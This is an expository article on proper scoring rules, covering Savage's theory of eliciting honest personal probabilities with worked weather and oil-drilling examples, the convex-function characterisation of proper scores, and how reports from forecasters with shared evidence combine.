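# Proper scoring rules: how Savage's method elicits honest probabilities, and its limits with AI systems

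## Beliefs, forecasts and scores

A scoring rule is a formula that awards points or money for a stated probability, depending on what then happens. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade rain forecasts, and AI developers use them to train and test models that state probabilities. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters who want the highest score on average can do no better than to state the probability they believe. The American statistician Leonard J. Savage set out the general theory in "Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations", published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in December 1971. His argument makes assumptions about what the forecaster wants and what the person paying can observe, and those assumptions can fail.

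### Why say 0.7?

Suppose a weather forecaster has studied the charts and thinks that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7. A television station asks her for a number. If viewers complain more about a ruined picnic than about carrying an umbrella for nothing, it is safer for her to say 0.9. Nobody can observe her belief directly, and tomorrow's weather will not show whether she reported it honestly, because both rain and a dry day are consistent with either number.

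Meteorologists have long had this worry. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that the usual ways of grading forecasts tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". He pointed out that it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect one's grade than to predict the weather.

The forecaster's *belief*, p, is the probability she assigns to rain given everything she knows, here 0.7. Her *report*, r, is the number she states. The report is *honest* when r equals p, even if p is a poor forecast. The *questioner* asks for the number and sets the payment. The forecaster cannot know her score before the outcome, but she can calculate her *expected score*, which is the average of her possible scores, each weighted by the probability she assigns to the outcome that produces it.

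Now suppose the station pays her more the more probability she put on what happened: r dollars if it rains and 1 − r dollars if it stays dry. This looks fair. A report of 0.7 brings 70 cents on a wet day and 30 cents on a dry one. Her expected payment is

0.7 × r + 0.3 × (1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r,

and this rises with every increase in r. The honest report is worth 58 cents to her, a report of 0.9 is worth 66 cents, and a report of 1 is worth 70. So she should say that rain is certain, which she does not believe.

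The same thing happens with other beliefs. For any p, the expected payment is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r, a straight line in r. It slopes upward when p is above one half and downward when p is below, so the best report is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. When p is exactly one half, every report has the same expected payment. The questioner therefore learns only which side of one half the belief is on, because a forecaster who believes 0.51 and one who believes 0.99 will both report 1.

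A curved payment can give the honest report the highest expected score. One example is the *quadratic score*, which is 1 minus the squared gap between the report and the outcome, with rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.79. Reports of 0.6 and 0.8 have an expected score of 0.78, and a report of 1 has 0.70. The rule is *strictly proper*, meaning that every report other than the honest one has a lower expected score. A rule is merely proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. A flat fee of ten dollars is proper but not strictly proper, because every report earns the same amount.

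### Personal probability

It is not obvious what her 0.7 measures. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) sorts the answers into three groups. On "objectivistic" views, probability applies to repeatable processes, such as tosses of a penny, and its size can be learned only by observing repetitions. The proposition that it will rain tomorrow then either has no probability or has probability 1 if true and 0 if false. On "necessary" views, probability is a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, independent of anyone's opinion.

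Savage held the "personalistic" view of probability, which he derived mainly from the work of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A personal probability measures how confident a particular person is in a particular proposition, such as Savage's example that it will rain tomorrow. Two reasonable people may have the same evidence and still assign different probabilities.

Savage tied confidence to choice because a feeling alone would be hard to measure. Suppose a forecaster can choose one of two tickets. The first pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. The second pays $100 if she draws a red ball, without looking, from an urn of 100 balls that she thinks are equally likely to be drawn. She chooses the rain ticket when 50 of the balls are red and the urn ticket when 90 are. If she is indifferent between the tickets when 70 are red, her personal probability of rain is 0.7. Both tickets offer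 the same prize, so how much she likes money doesn't affect the result.

Savage's own construction is more general. He laid down seven postulates about a person's preferences among acts and derived from them both a probability for each event and a utility, a numerical scale of how much the person values each consequence. Savage acknowledged that this person is highly idealized. For instance, the person cannot be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that logic alone can settle, as real people can be.

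On this view, a belief has no further quantity to match. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on the last section of Savage's 1971 paper, writes that there is ultimately no fixed but unknown "true probability", only the number a person settles on after making full use of logic and experience. The questioner therefore cannot test a report of 0.7 by comparing it with the real chance of rain, but can instead set a payment that depends on the report and the weather, which are both observable.

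None of this puts beliefs beyond criticism. A person can be badly informed, and a run of forecasts can fit events well or poorly.

### Honest, accurate and calibrated

Honesty, accuracy and calibration are different properties, though people often treat them as much the same when they praise a forecaster. A forecaster is honest if her reports match her beliefs. She is more accurate the closer her reports are to the outcomes, and her average score is one measure of this. Calibration applies only to a series of forecasts. She is calibrated if the events she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities she uses.

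In a hypothetical town, it rains on 50 days out of 100. Anyone who can read the weather charts can sort the days into 50 that look wet and 50 that look dry. It rains on 45of the wet-looking days and 5 of the dry-looking ones. The town has three forecasters. A newcomer from the desert cannot read the charts and sincerely believes the probability of rain is 0.1 every day. A cautious forecaster reads the charts well and believes the probability is 0.9 on wet-looking days and 0.1 on dry-looking days, but he says 0.5 every day so that nobody can blame him. A showy forecaster has the same beliefs as the cautious one but rounds them to 1 and 0.

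| Forecaster | Reports | Honest? | Calibrated? | Average quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.1 every day | Yes | No: "10%" events happen half the time | 0.59 |
| Cautious | 0.5 every day | No | Yes | 0.75 |
| Showy | 1 or 0 | No | No: "100%" events happen 90% of the time | 0.90 |

The newcomer is honest but neither calibrated nor accurate. The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but he misstates his belief on all hundred days and scores no better than someone who has no charts and knows only the climate. The showy forecaster is the accurate one, though she is neither honest nor calibrated. She and the cautious forecaster would each have averaged 0.91 if they had reported their beliefs. Her exaggeration worsens her score, as it must under a strictly proper rule, but only by a hundredth of a point a day.

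Brier had the cautious forecaster in mind when he warned against judging forecasts by calibration alone. He compared 85 rain forecasts with the outcomes and found that the stated probabilities were related to the observed frequencies, though the forecaster needed to adjust his scale. He added that even a good match would not show how useful the forecasts were, because that also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

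An honest report can be useful even when the belief behind it is poor. Savage gave an extreme example in his 1971 paper, in a passage that Sono reproduces. He described a "perfect fool", an expert who each time rates exactly one outcome as extremely unlikely, and that outcome always happens. This expert is as useful as one who knows everything, because the questioner can predict the outcome from the mistake. In a more ordinary case, a questioner might notice that an expert is too pessimistic and correct for it. That works until the expert suspects the correction and adjusts the reports in advance. Savage warned that the two may then be "on the escalator to perdition". The correction works only if the expert reports an unadjusted belief, which is a good part of the reason for wanting honesty as well as accuracy.

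### From the Weather Bureau to Savage

Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau proposed an early form of the quadratic score as a remedy for hedging. He added up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome over all the possible classes of weather and averaged the sums over the occasions, so 0 was perfect and 2 was the worst possible score. His example was ten forecasts of rain or no rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. With two classes each miss counts twice, so his score can be halved, then subtracted from 1 to make higher better. On that scale the ten forecasts score about 0.905. Saying 0.3 every time would have scored 0.79, and saying 0.2, as someone might from climate records, 0.78.

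Brier's mathematical proof was fairly narrow. It showed that among forecasters who give the same probability on every occasion, the best score goes to the one who states the relative frequency with which the event occurred. He asserted, but did not prove, that a forecaster whose beliefs vary also does best by stating each of them. He also reported a trial in which the Bureau had used the score for several months on experimental forecasts of rain and snow over six-hour periods. Some people objected to the score at first. Brier attributed most of the criticism to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how seldom anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

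In 1952 the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a different rule, the *logarithmic score*, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The computer scientist John McCarthy approached the problem through economics in his 1956 paper, "Measures of the value of information", and later recalled its set-up in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik (McCarthy 1981). A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he states and the weather that follows. The client first needs the weatherman to state his actual subjective probabilities, which already restricts the payment formula. McCarthy then supposed that the weatherman could also run experiments at his own expense, and looked for a payment that would lead him to run exactly the experiments the client would choose if the client were paying for them. The solution amounted to selling the weatherman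 the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather at the odds that held before any experiment. McCarthy also admitted in the letter that a reader had found an error in the case of only two possible weathers, and that he had lost interest and never understood exactly what the issue was.

Savage's 1971 paper grew out of an exchange with de Finetti that, according to Sono, went on for at least ten years. Savage died suddenly on 1 November 1971, and the paper appeared in December. In it he named Brier's article as the earliest reference he knew of and called McCarthy's note "pioneering". Also in December, Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) built on McCarthy's note too. Their paper, *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex functions to generalize McCarthy's description of which rules are proper.

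### What Savage wanted it for

Nine of the paper's ten sections are mathematics. The tenth, "Practical sidelights", covers practical use, and Savage began it by apologizing for having done no practical work in the area. He included it because he thought the mathematics would mislead readers without it.

Savage first considers experts. People want to know whether the weatherman thinks it will rain, whether the doctor expects a recovery, whether the lawyer would settle out of court and whether the geologist thinks there is oil at the bottom of the hole. Outside betting, few experts had answered such questions with numbers. Radio and television forecasters had recently begun to, though Savage remarked that some seemed very vague about what they meant by a probability. He defined "expert" broadly, as any "mechanism, possibly with human components" that produces numbers for someone to consider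 in place of his or her own probabilities. He was probably thinking of panels and weighted averages of opinions, but the definition also fits a language model.

Savage's second proposed use was in schools. In an ordinary multiple-choice test, a pupil who has narrowed four answers down to two must pick one, and a lucky guess gets the same mark as knowledge. Savage would have the pupil spread probability over the four answers, and would mark the result with a proper scoring rule or a rough version of one. Each question would take longer, but the examiner would learn more from it. He cared most about the effect on the pupils. He thought ordinary tests encourage people to act and speak as though they were certain when they are only fairly sure, and to treat an opinion as worthless when it is not very strong. He wanted children to start learning early to gauge the strength of their own opinions.

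Savage also suggested using scoring rules to find out what one thinks oneself. It is "by no means easy to elicit your own probabilities", he wrote, because opinions are vague and first reactions often change a good deal on reflection. People who had experimented on themselves and others generally felt that practice with scoring rules made them quicker and more accurate, though Savage granted that this was hard to test by experiment and even to state precisely. If practice does turn a vague opinion into a number, that raises a difficulty for the whole method, because the forecaster may not have started with a belief of exactly 0.7 to report. She may have thought only that the event was likelier than not, by a fair margin. A payment for honesty gives her a reason to work out a number, but no information about what it should be.

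## How a proper score makes the honest report the best one

For a report of r, the quadratic score pays 1 − (1 − r)² if it rains and 1 − r² if it stays dry. Take the forecaster who believes 0.7 and is tempted to say 0.9. On a wet day the exaggeration earns her 0.99, a little more than the 0.91 she would get for saying 0.7. On a dry day it earns her only 0.19, against 0.51. Weighted by her belief, saying 0.9 is worth

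0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75,

while the honest report is worth 0.79. The 0.04 she gives up is the square of 0.2, the amount by which she misstated her belief. The same holds for any belief p and any report r, because a little algebra turns the expected score into

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term contains the report. It is zero when r equals p, and it lowers the total otherwise.

If she raises her report slightly from r, her wet-day score rises at a rate of 2(1 − r) and her dry-day score falls at a rate of 2r. At 0.7 those rates are 0.6 and 1.4. She believes the chance of rain is 0.7, so the expected gain (0.7 × 0.6) exactly cancels the expected loss (0.3 × 1.4). At 0.9 the rates are 0.2 and 1.8, so the expected loss is larger than the expected gain and she would do better to lower her report. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on eliciting beliefs, shows that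 for any smooth proper score, the wet-day gain and the dry-day loss at a report of r must be in the ratio 1 − r to r, though proper scores can differ in how steep they are.

### Three scores for one belief

Under the logarithmic score, taken with natural logarithms, the honest report of 0.7 has an expected score of about −0.611, and the report of 0.9 has one of about −0.765. The scores are negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. This doesn't affect the forecaster's choice, which depends only on which report has the higher expected score.

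The *spherical score* divides the probability she gave to what happened by √(r² + (1 − r)²). This square root is the length of an arrow from the origin of a graph to the point (r, 1 − r). Dividing by it rescales the arrow to a length of 1, so her two possible scores are the coordinates of a point on a circle, which gives the score its name. Her expected score is the length of the arrow for her belief times the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the one for her report. It is highest when the two arrows point the same way, which happens only when she reports her belief.

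Here is what a forecaster who believes 0.7 can expect from four different reports:

| Score | Says 0.5 | Says 0.7 | Says 0.9 | Says 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.750 | 0.790 | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| Logarithmic | −0.693 | −0.611 | −0.765 | minus infinity |
| Spherical | 0.707 | 0.762 | 0.729 | 0.700 |

All three scores rank 0.7 first, but they differ on 0.5 and 0.9. The quadratic score rates the two equally, the logarithmic score ranks 0.5 higher, and the spherical score ranks 0.9 higher. Hu and Kash (2025) stress in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* that proper scores all rank the same report first but can rank two imperfect reports in opposite orders. A questioner who only wants honesty can ignore this difference, but it matters when comparing two mediocre forecasters.

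### A menu of bets

Savage's theory gives a common reason why the three formulas work, even though they look unrelated. Healy builds up the theory from a short menu of bets.

Suppose the television station offers the forecaster a choice of two bets. One pays $100 if it rains and the other pays $100 if it stays dry. If she believes the chance of rain is p, the bets are worth 100p and 100(1 − p) dollars to her, so she picks the rain bet when p is above one half. Now the station adds a third option, a flat $75 whatever the weather. She will take the rain bet only if p is above 0.75, the dry bet only if p is below 0.25, and the $75 if p is in between. Her choice now reveals which of three ranges her belief falls in, instead of which of two.

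The station can add a bet that pays $91 if it rains and $51 if it does not, along with its mirror image. The 91/51 bet is worth 51 + 40p dollars to her, which beats the flat $75 when p is above 0.6 and beats the rain bet when p is below 0.85. The menu now divides the possible values of p into five ranges, and further bets can narrow them. In the limit, the menu has a separate bet for every probability.

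The menu of bets is endless, so the station uses her report to choose one for her. If she reports r, she gets the bet that is best for someone who believes r. If she reports 0.9 when she believes 0.7, she gets the bet that is best for someone who believes 0.9, which is worse for her by her own estimate. The 91/51 bet is the quadratic score for a report of 0.7, in units of a hundred dollars.

A graph can show the menu of bets, with the forecaster's belief, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and her expected payment on the vertical axis. Each bet is a straight line that runs from what it pays on a dry day, at the left edge, to what it pays on a wet day, at the right edge. The highest points that any of the lines reach above each belief form a curve, G(p), which is the most that a forecaster with belief p can expect to get from the menu.

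G is always *convex*, which means that the straight line joining any two of its points never passes below it. For example, G(0.5) is the expected value of the best bet for a forecaster who believes 0.5. That bet's expected value is a straight line when plotted against belief, so its value at 0.5 is the average of its values at 0.1 and 0.9. A forecaster who believed 0.1 or 0.9 could choose the same bet or a better one, so G(0.5) can be no higher than the average of G(0.1) and G(0.9).

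When G is convex, more information also never lowers a forecaster's expected score. Suppose she gives an event a probability of 0.5 this evening but expects the morning charts to move her estimate to 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chances. Under the quadratic score, waiting for the charts raises her expected score from 0.75 to 0.91.

### Why a tangent is enough

The line for the report r touches G at r, where that bet is the best available, and it never rises above G anywhere else. It is therefore the tangent to the curve at r. If G′(r) is the slope there, a forecaster who believes p and reports r expects

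S(r; p) = G(r) + G′(r)(p − r).

The two actual payments are the heights of this line at the edges of the graph: G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if it rains and G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not.

Any convex curve G gives a proper scoring rule if each report is scored using the tangent to the curve at that report. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a score equal to the tangent's height at p. If she reports p, she expects G(p), because the tangent touches the curve there. If she reports something else, her score comes from the tangent at another point, which can't be above the curve at p. Honesty is therefore never the worse choice, and her expected loss from misreporting is the gap between the curve and that tangent at p.

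For the quadratic score, the curve is G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), with slope 2p − 1. The forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 is scored along the tangent at 0.9, where the curve has height 0.91 and slope 0.8. She therefore expects 0.91 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.75, which is 0.04 less than the 0.79 she would expect from reporting 0.7. The logarithmic score comes from the curve p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The spherical score comes from √(p² + (1 − p)²).

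Paying r dollars for rain and 1 − r dollars for a dry day fails this test. At a belief of 0.7, the line for the honest report is below the line for a report of 1, so it is not tangent to the upper edge of the menu.

It remains to show that no proper score escapes the recipe. Start from any proper score, however odd its formula. Each report r carries two payments, one for rain and one for a dry day, so its expected value is a straight line in p. Let G(p) be what an honest forecaster with belief p expects. Because the score is proper, no other report's line is higher than the honest one at p. G is therefore the upper edge of a collection of straight lines, which makes it convex. The line for r meets G at r and never rises above it, so it is a tangent. Every proper score for a yes-or-no event therefore has the form given above. (At a sharp corner of G, several lines touch the curve without crossing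 it, and the questioner may use any one of them.)

The score is strictly proper if the convex curve G has no straight stretches. Suppose the tangent at r also touches the curve at a different belief p, so that a forecaster who believes p loses nothing by reporting r. The curve cannot drop below the tangent, and because it is convex, it cannot rise above the line joining the two points. That line is the tangent itself, so G must be straight between p and r.

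McCarthy stated a version of the theorem without proof in his 1956 note, which Claude Shannon placed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hendrickson and Buehler later supplied the proof. Savage worked out his own representation for a finite list of outcomes and called it "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, turned it into a rigorous theorem that also covers curves with corners. Their version allows a score of minus infinity, but only when the forecaster gave a probability of zero to something that then happens. They also proved the general result for almost any kind of forecast, such as a full distribution for tomorrow's temperature.

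The theorem leaves the questioner free to choose the curve, and Healy gives two facts that help explain why the quadratic score is popular. If the questioner accepts only multiples of ten per cent, the best permitted report under the quadratic score is always the one nearest to the belief. No other proper score has this property, except rescaled versions of the quadratic score.

The expected payment a forecaster loses through a small misstatement depends on how sharply G bends near their true belief. If payments must stay between 0 and 1, the slope of G, which equals the wet-day payment minus the dry-day payment, must stay between −1 and 1, so it can rise by at most 2 over the whole range of beliefs. The quadratic score spreads that rise evenly. Any other score within the same limits bends less than the quadratic score somewhere, and a small misstatement there loses the forecaster less.

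### More than two outcomes

Tomorrow may bring rain, snow or neither. A belief is now three probabilities that add up to 1, and it corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty of each outcome. G becomes a bowl above the triangle. A report buys the flat plane that touches the bowl directly above it, and the payment is the height of that plane over the corner for what actually happens. In symbols, the payment for report r when outcome i occurs is

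S(r, i) = G(r) + G′(r) · (eᵢ − r),

where eᵢ is the corner for outcome i, G′(r) is the list of slopes, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. A forecaster with belief p expects G(r) + G′(r) · (p − r). The plane never rises above the bowl, so the proof is the same as before.

With three or more outcomes, the quadratic score, unlike the logarithmic score, depends on how a forecaster divides probability among the outcomes that did not happen. Suppose one forecaster gives rain, snow and neither the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, another gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and it rains. Both get the same logarithmic score because both gave rain 0.6. The quadratic score, here 1 minus half the sum of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, is 0.88 for the first forecaster and 0.84 for the second.

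Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in the 1960s that, among smooth formulas, the logarithmic score is the only proper one that ignores how the forecaster divides the remaining probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the smoothness condition is unnecessary. Whether a score should ignore that division depends on what the questioner wants. The logarithmic score has a clear appeal for judging how well the forecaster anticipated what happened.

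Savage observed, in a passage that Sono quotes, that there are as many proper scores for three outcomes as there are convex functions over the triangle. He found the search for the best one "surprisingly unproductive". An ideal forecaster gives the same answer under every proper score, even when the sums at stake are tiny. Any reason to prefer one score must therefore come from how real forecasters fall short of the ideal, including how much effort they put into each part of the question.

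### A share in a business

Savage made the convex curve less abstract with the example of an oil company that gives its geologist a small fraction of all its profits and losses. The company also promises to make every decision as if the geologist's stated probabilities were its own. If she misstates them, the company makes decisions she believes are wrong, and she bears part of the cost.

In an invented example, the company can drill, for a profit of $8 million if there is oil and a loss of $2 million if there is none, or sell its lease for $1 million. Drilling has the higher expected profit when the probability of oil is above 0.3. The geologist believes the probability is 0.7 and owns 1% of the business. If she reports 0.7, the company drills and she expects $50,000. If she reports 0.2, it sells and she gets $10,000, so she has no reason to mislead the company into selling.

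She has no reason to be precise either. If she says 0.9, the company still drills and she still expects $50,000. Her G is level up to 0.3 and then climbs in a straight line. Savage called such straight stretches "flat places", even when they slope. A score that has them is only weakly proper. This one elicits just what the company needs for its decision, which is whether her probability is above or below 0.3.

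To learn the geologist's exact probability, the company needs a decision that changes with every change in her belief. Suppose it can choose any size of operation x between 0 and 1. An operation of size x costs x² million dollars and brings in 2x million if there is oil. If the probability of oil is p, the expected profit in millions is 2px − x², which equals p² − (x − p)², so the best size is p. If the company sets x equal to the geologist's report, misstating p lowers its expected profit by the square of the error, in millions of dollars. If the company also receives a flat million whenever there is no oil, its profit in millions is the quadratic score. Her report can't affect that extra million, so the payment doesn't change what she should report.

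Every proper score works like a share in some business, possibly a fictional one. For a yes-or-no event, the statistician Mark Schervish found a particularly helpful business in 1989, and Gneiting and Raftery give a proof for scores that meet mild conditions. The business is a crowd of people who each have one yes-or-no decision to make. Suppose each person loses 1 by getting soaked and q by carrying an umbrella, where q is between 0 and 1 and differs from person to person. Each person carries an umbrella when the forecast probability of rain is above their own q.

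Now suppose the values of q are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a town, and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7 but reports 0.9. She misleads only the people with q between 0.7 and 0.9, a fifth of the town. Someone with q = 0.8 loses 0.8 by taking an umbrella, when by her own belief he would lose 0.7 on average without one. His expected loss from the exaggeration is therefore 0.1, which is also the average for the misled group, so the expected loss per inhabitant is 0.02. The quadratic score doubles this loss, which gives 0.04 again, so her penalty is proportional to the harm she expects her exaggeration to do.

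The logarithmic score corresponds to a different town, where many people's umbrellas cost either almost nothing or almost as much as a soaking. The difference between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of rain matters a great deal to these people. A forecaster who believes 0.01 and says 0.001 loses about 0.014 under the logarithmic score but less than 0.0001 under the quadratic one. The textbook chapter *Scoring Rules* calls this sensitivity either good or bad, depending on what one wants to reward. It hardly matters when forecasting rain for a picnic, but it might matter more than anything else when forecasting dam failures.

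Savage also thought the business model was a good source of scores that treat some errors as worse than others. Suppose a forecaster is fairly sure that the home team will win. Most people feel that she is less wrong if the match is drawn than if the home team loses. Savage suspected that they feel this because they have in mind some use for the forecast in which the first mistake does less harm. He traced the idea to Gauss, who had proposed losses in a game of chance as a model for the incentive to estimate accurately, even in purely academic work. Savage liked the proposal but thought nobody could decisively establish or refute it.

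Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, ask when a measure of the information in a piece of news matches what the news would be worth to someone with a decision to make. They find that payments based on such measures are the only ones that never give a person a reason to delay revealing what she knows.

### Means, medians and most likely values

Some forecasts are of an amount, such as tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres. Asking for the probability of every possible amount would be tedious, but a score can often elicit a single summary of the forecaster's belief instead.

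The quadratic score elicits the *mean*. Suppose a forecaster reports m for an uncertain amount x and receives 1 − (x − m)². Her expected loss, the average of (x − m)² under her belief, is the variance of that belief plus the squared distance between m and her mean. She can't change the variance, so she does best by reporting her mean. Probabilities are a special case. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 has a mean of 0.7.

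If the penalty is the distance between report and outcome, without squaring, the best report is the *median*, the amount that she thinks the rainfall is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Raising her report by a millimetre moves it closer to all the larger amounts and further from all the smaller ones, and the two effects balance when half the probability lies on each side. This also explains why the payment that looked fair fails. Paying r for rain and 1 − r for a dry day amounts to paying 1 minus the distance between report and outcome, so it elicits the median of an outcome that can only be 0 or 1. For a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7, that median is 1.

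Other *quantiles* need different penalties for reports that are too low and too high. To get the amount she thinks the rainfall has a 90% chance of staying below, the questioner makes the penalty per millimetre nine times as large when the rain exceeds the report as when it falls below it.

Hu and Kash list the variance among the summaries that no score can elicit directly. If one report is the best for two different beliefs, it is also the best for any mixture of them, because its expected score under the mixture is an average of its expected scores under the two beliefs, and no other report does better under either. The variance is zero for someone certain of no rain, and also for someone certain of 10 millimetres, so a score that elicited the variance would make zero the best report for both. It would then also make zero the best report for a forecaster who gives each amount an even chance,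 although her variance is 25. The questioner can get the variance indirectly by eliciting the mean and the mean of the square, then subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the square.

A score also cannot elicit the single most likely value of a continuous quantity, its *mode*, but for a different reason. Suppose the forecaster's probabilities for tomorrow's rainfall peak smoothly at 10 millimetres, and she then moves 1% of her probability into a very narrow range around 40. If the range is narrow enough, the probability density is highest there, so her mode becomes 40. But as long as payments are bounded, the change shifts the expected score of any report only slightly, and moving less probability shifts it even less. If reporting 10 had a clearly higher expected score than reporting 40 before the change, it still does, even though 10 is no longer her mode. When there are only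 a few possible outcomes, the questioner can elicit the most likely one by paying a fixed prize for naming the outcome that happens.

### The premises

The proof that honesty pays best is short, but it relies on five premises.

1. **The forecaster has one definite probability.** The proof compares the curve and the tangents at a single point p. Suppose instead that she can say only that the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, and that she judges each report by its worst expected score over that range. *Dual Scoring* describes a result from Grünwald and Dawid (2004) that covers this case: she behaves as if she had picked the probability in her range at which a convex function is lowest. Under the quadratic score she reports 0.5. If the questioner adds a bonus of one point whenever it rains, she reports 0.3, although the bonus would not change the answer of a forecaster with a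 definite belief.

2. **The forecaster values the score in proportion to its size and gains nothing else from the report.** Expected scores are averages of points, so they guide her choice only if each additional point is worth as much to her as the last. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, state both halves of the assumption: their expert is neutral towards risk and cares only about her reward from the score. Savage warned that a geologist with a share in the company might still care more about appearing worthy of promotion than about being worthy of it.

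3. **The questioner observes the event and computes the score from it.** A report buys one payment for rain and another for a dry day. If the questioner never learns which occurred, or pays according to something other than the weather, she no longer faces the bet that the tangent describes.

4. **The report affects neither the event nor whether anyone observes it.** In the graph, her belief stays at p while she compares one tangent with another. If saying 0.9 instead of 0.7 would itself change the chance of the event, each report has to be valued at a different point on the horizontal axis, and the tangent at p may no longer be the best one.

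5. **The payment depends on no one else's report.** The two payments attached to r must be the same whatever other forecasters say. A prize for the best forecast of the day breaks this premise even if the judges use a strictly proper score to decide who wins.

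## Why forecasters' knowledge need not be independent

None of the five premises concerns how one forecaster's knowledge relates to another's. Savage's paper, as Sono describes it, is about eliciting a probability as one person's opinion, and that person may be the only forecaster. But questioners often consult several people, and those people often rely on the same evidence. For example, they may be weather forecasters who look at the same satellite pictures or financial analysts who read the same company accounts. The overlap doesn't weaken anyone's reason to be honest, but it can badly mislead a questioner who combines the reports.

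### Three ways for evidence to be related

Suppose an oil company will drill at a site whatever anyone says, so it will find out whether there is oil. Its two geologists, Ann and Ben, both start with a 0.5 probability of oil. Each then sees the result of a test that comes up positive at 80% of sites with oil and 20% of sites without. A result that a geologist has but the company lacks is called a *private signal*.

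Two signals are *independent* if learning one gives no information about the other. The probability of any pair of results is then the product of their separate probabilities. Here, *correlated* loosely means not independent. Two signals are *conditionally independent* if learning one gives no information about the other to someone who already knows whether there is oil.

Conditionally independent signals are usually correlated. Suppose a site is equally likely to have oil or be dry, and Ann and Ben run separate tests with unrelated errors, each 80% accurate at either kind of site. If there is oil, Ben's test has an 80% chance of being positive whatever Ann's result was. But before anyone drills, their results have a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 chance of agreeing, compared with 0.5 for unrelated results, because both depend on whether there is oil. If Ann and Ben read the same test instead,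 their signals always agree, and they stay correlated even once we know whether there is oil.

Signals can also be independent without being conditionally independent. Suppose Ann sees one fair coin, Ben sees another, and the event is that the coins match. Neither coin gives any information about the other, but anyone who sees one coin and knows that they match can work out the other.

### Only the forecaster's own belief counts

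Ann's test is positive. Out of 100 sites like this one, 50 have oil, and the test is positive at 40 of those and at 10 of the dry ones. So 40 of the 50 positive sites have oil, and her belief is 0.8. If a report of r pays S(r, 1) when there is oil and S(r, 0) when there is none, her expected score is

0.8 × S(r, 1) + 0.2 × S(r, 0).

Her expected score depends only on her belief, her report and the two possible outcomes, not on anything about Ben. If the rule is strictly proper, her best report is 0.8, and so is Ben's if his result is positive.

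Ann might still worry that Ben has evidence she lacks. Her 0.8 already allows for that. If the tests are separate, she thinks there is a 0.68 chance that Ben's is positive too, in which case the probability of oil given both results is 16/17. There is a 0.32 chance that his is negative, and then the two results cancel and leave 0.5. The average is

0.68 × 16/17 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8.

If they read the same test, Ben's result is certain to be positive and the probability given both results is already 0.8. Either way, she expects a quadratic score of 0.84 from reporting 0.8, and less from any other report. This is because the expected score of a given report is linear in the belief, so Ann gets the same result whether she averages over everything Ben might know before or after calculating her score. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope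 and Making Truth-telling Focal* that under the Brier score, the best report of an uncertain probability is its mean.

So the company can set the payment, and Ann can answer, without knowing whether there were two tests or one. Ben's answer does not affect her payment. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, calls honesty under a proper score a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the other players do, provided the forecaster is neutral towards risk.

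A questioner might have other reasons to compare forecasters. Lehmann quotes the economists Ottaviani and Sørensen, who see no gain in tying a forecaster's reward to others' messages when the observed outcome is "sufficient" for those messages. They add that doing so might give forecasters a better incentive to be accurate if their signals are conditionally dependent or the outcome is observed with noise. Conditional independence therefore affects whether the questioner could improve on separate scores, though separate scores make honesty best with or without it.

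### Combining the reports

The company now has two reports of 0.8, and to combine them into one probability it does need to know how the evidence behind them is related. If Ann and Ben read the same test, Ben's report adds nothing to Ann's and the answer is 0.8. If they ran separate tests, the company has more evidence than either of them.

The geologists started with odds of 1 to 1 that the site had oil. A positive result is four times as likely at a site with oil as at a dry one, so it multiplies the odds by four. Two conditionally independent positive results bring the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

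Suppose the company doesn't know whether the geologists shared one test or used two separate ones, and thinks the two cases equally likely. At a site with oil, both geologists get a positive result with probability 0.8 if they share a test and 0.64 if they don't, for an average of 0.72. At a dry site, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.04, for an average of 0.12. The odds of oil are then 6 to 1, and the probability of oil is about 0.86.

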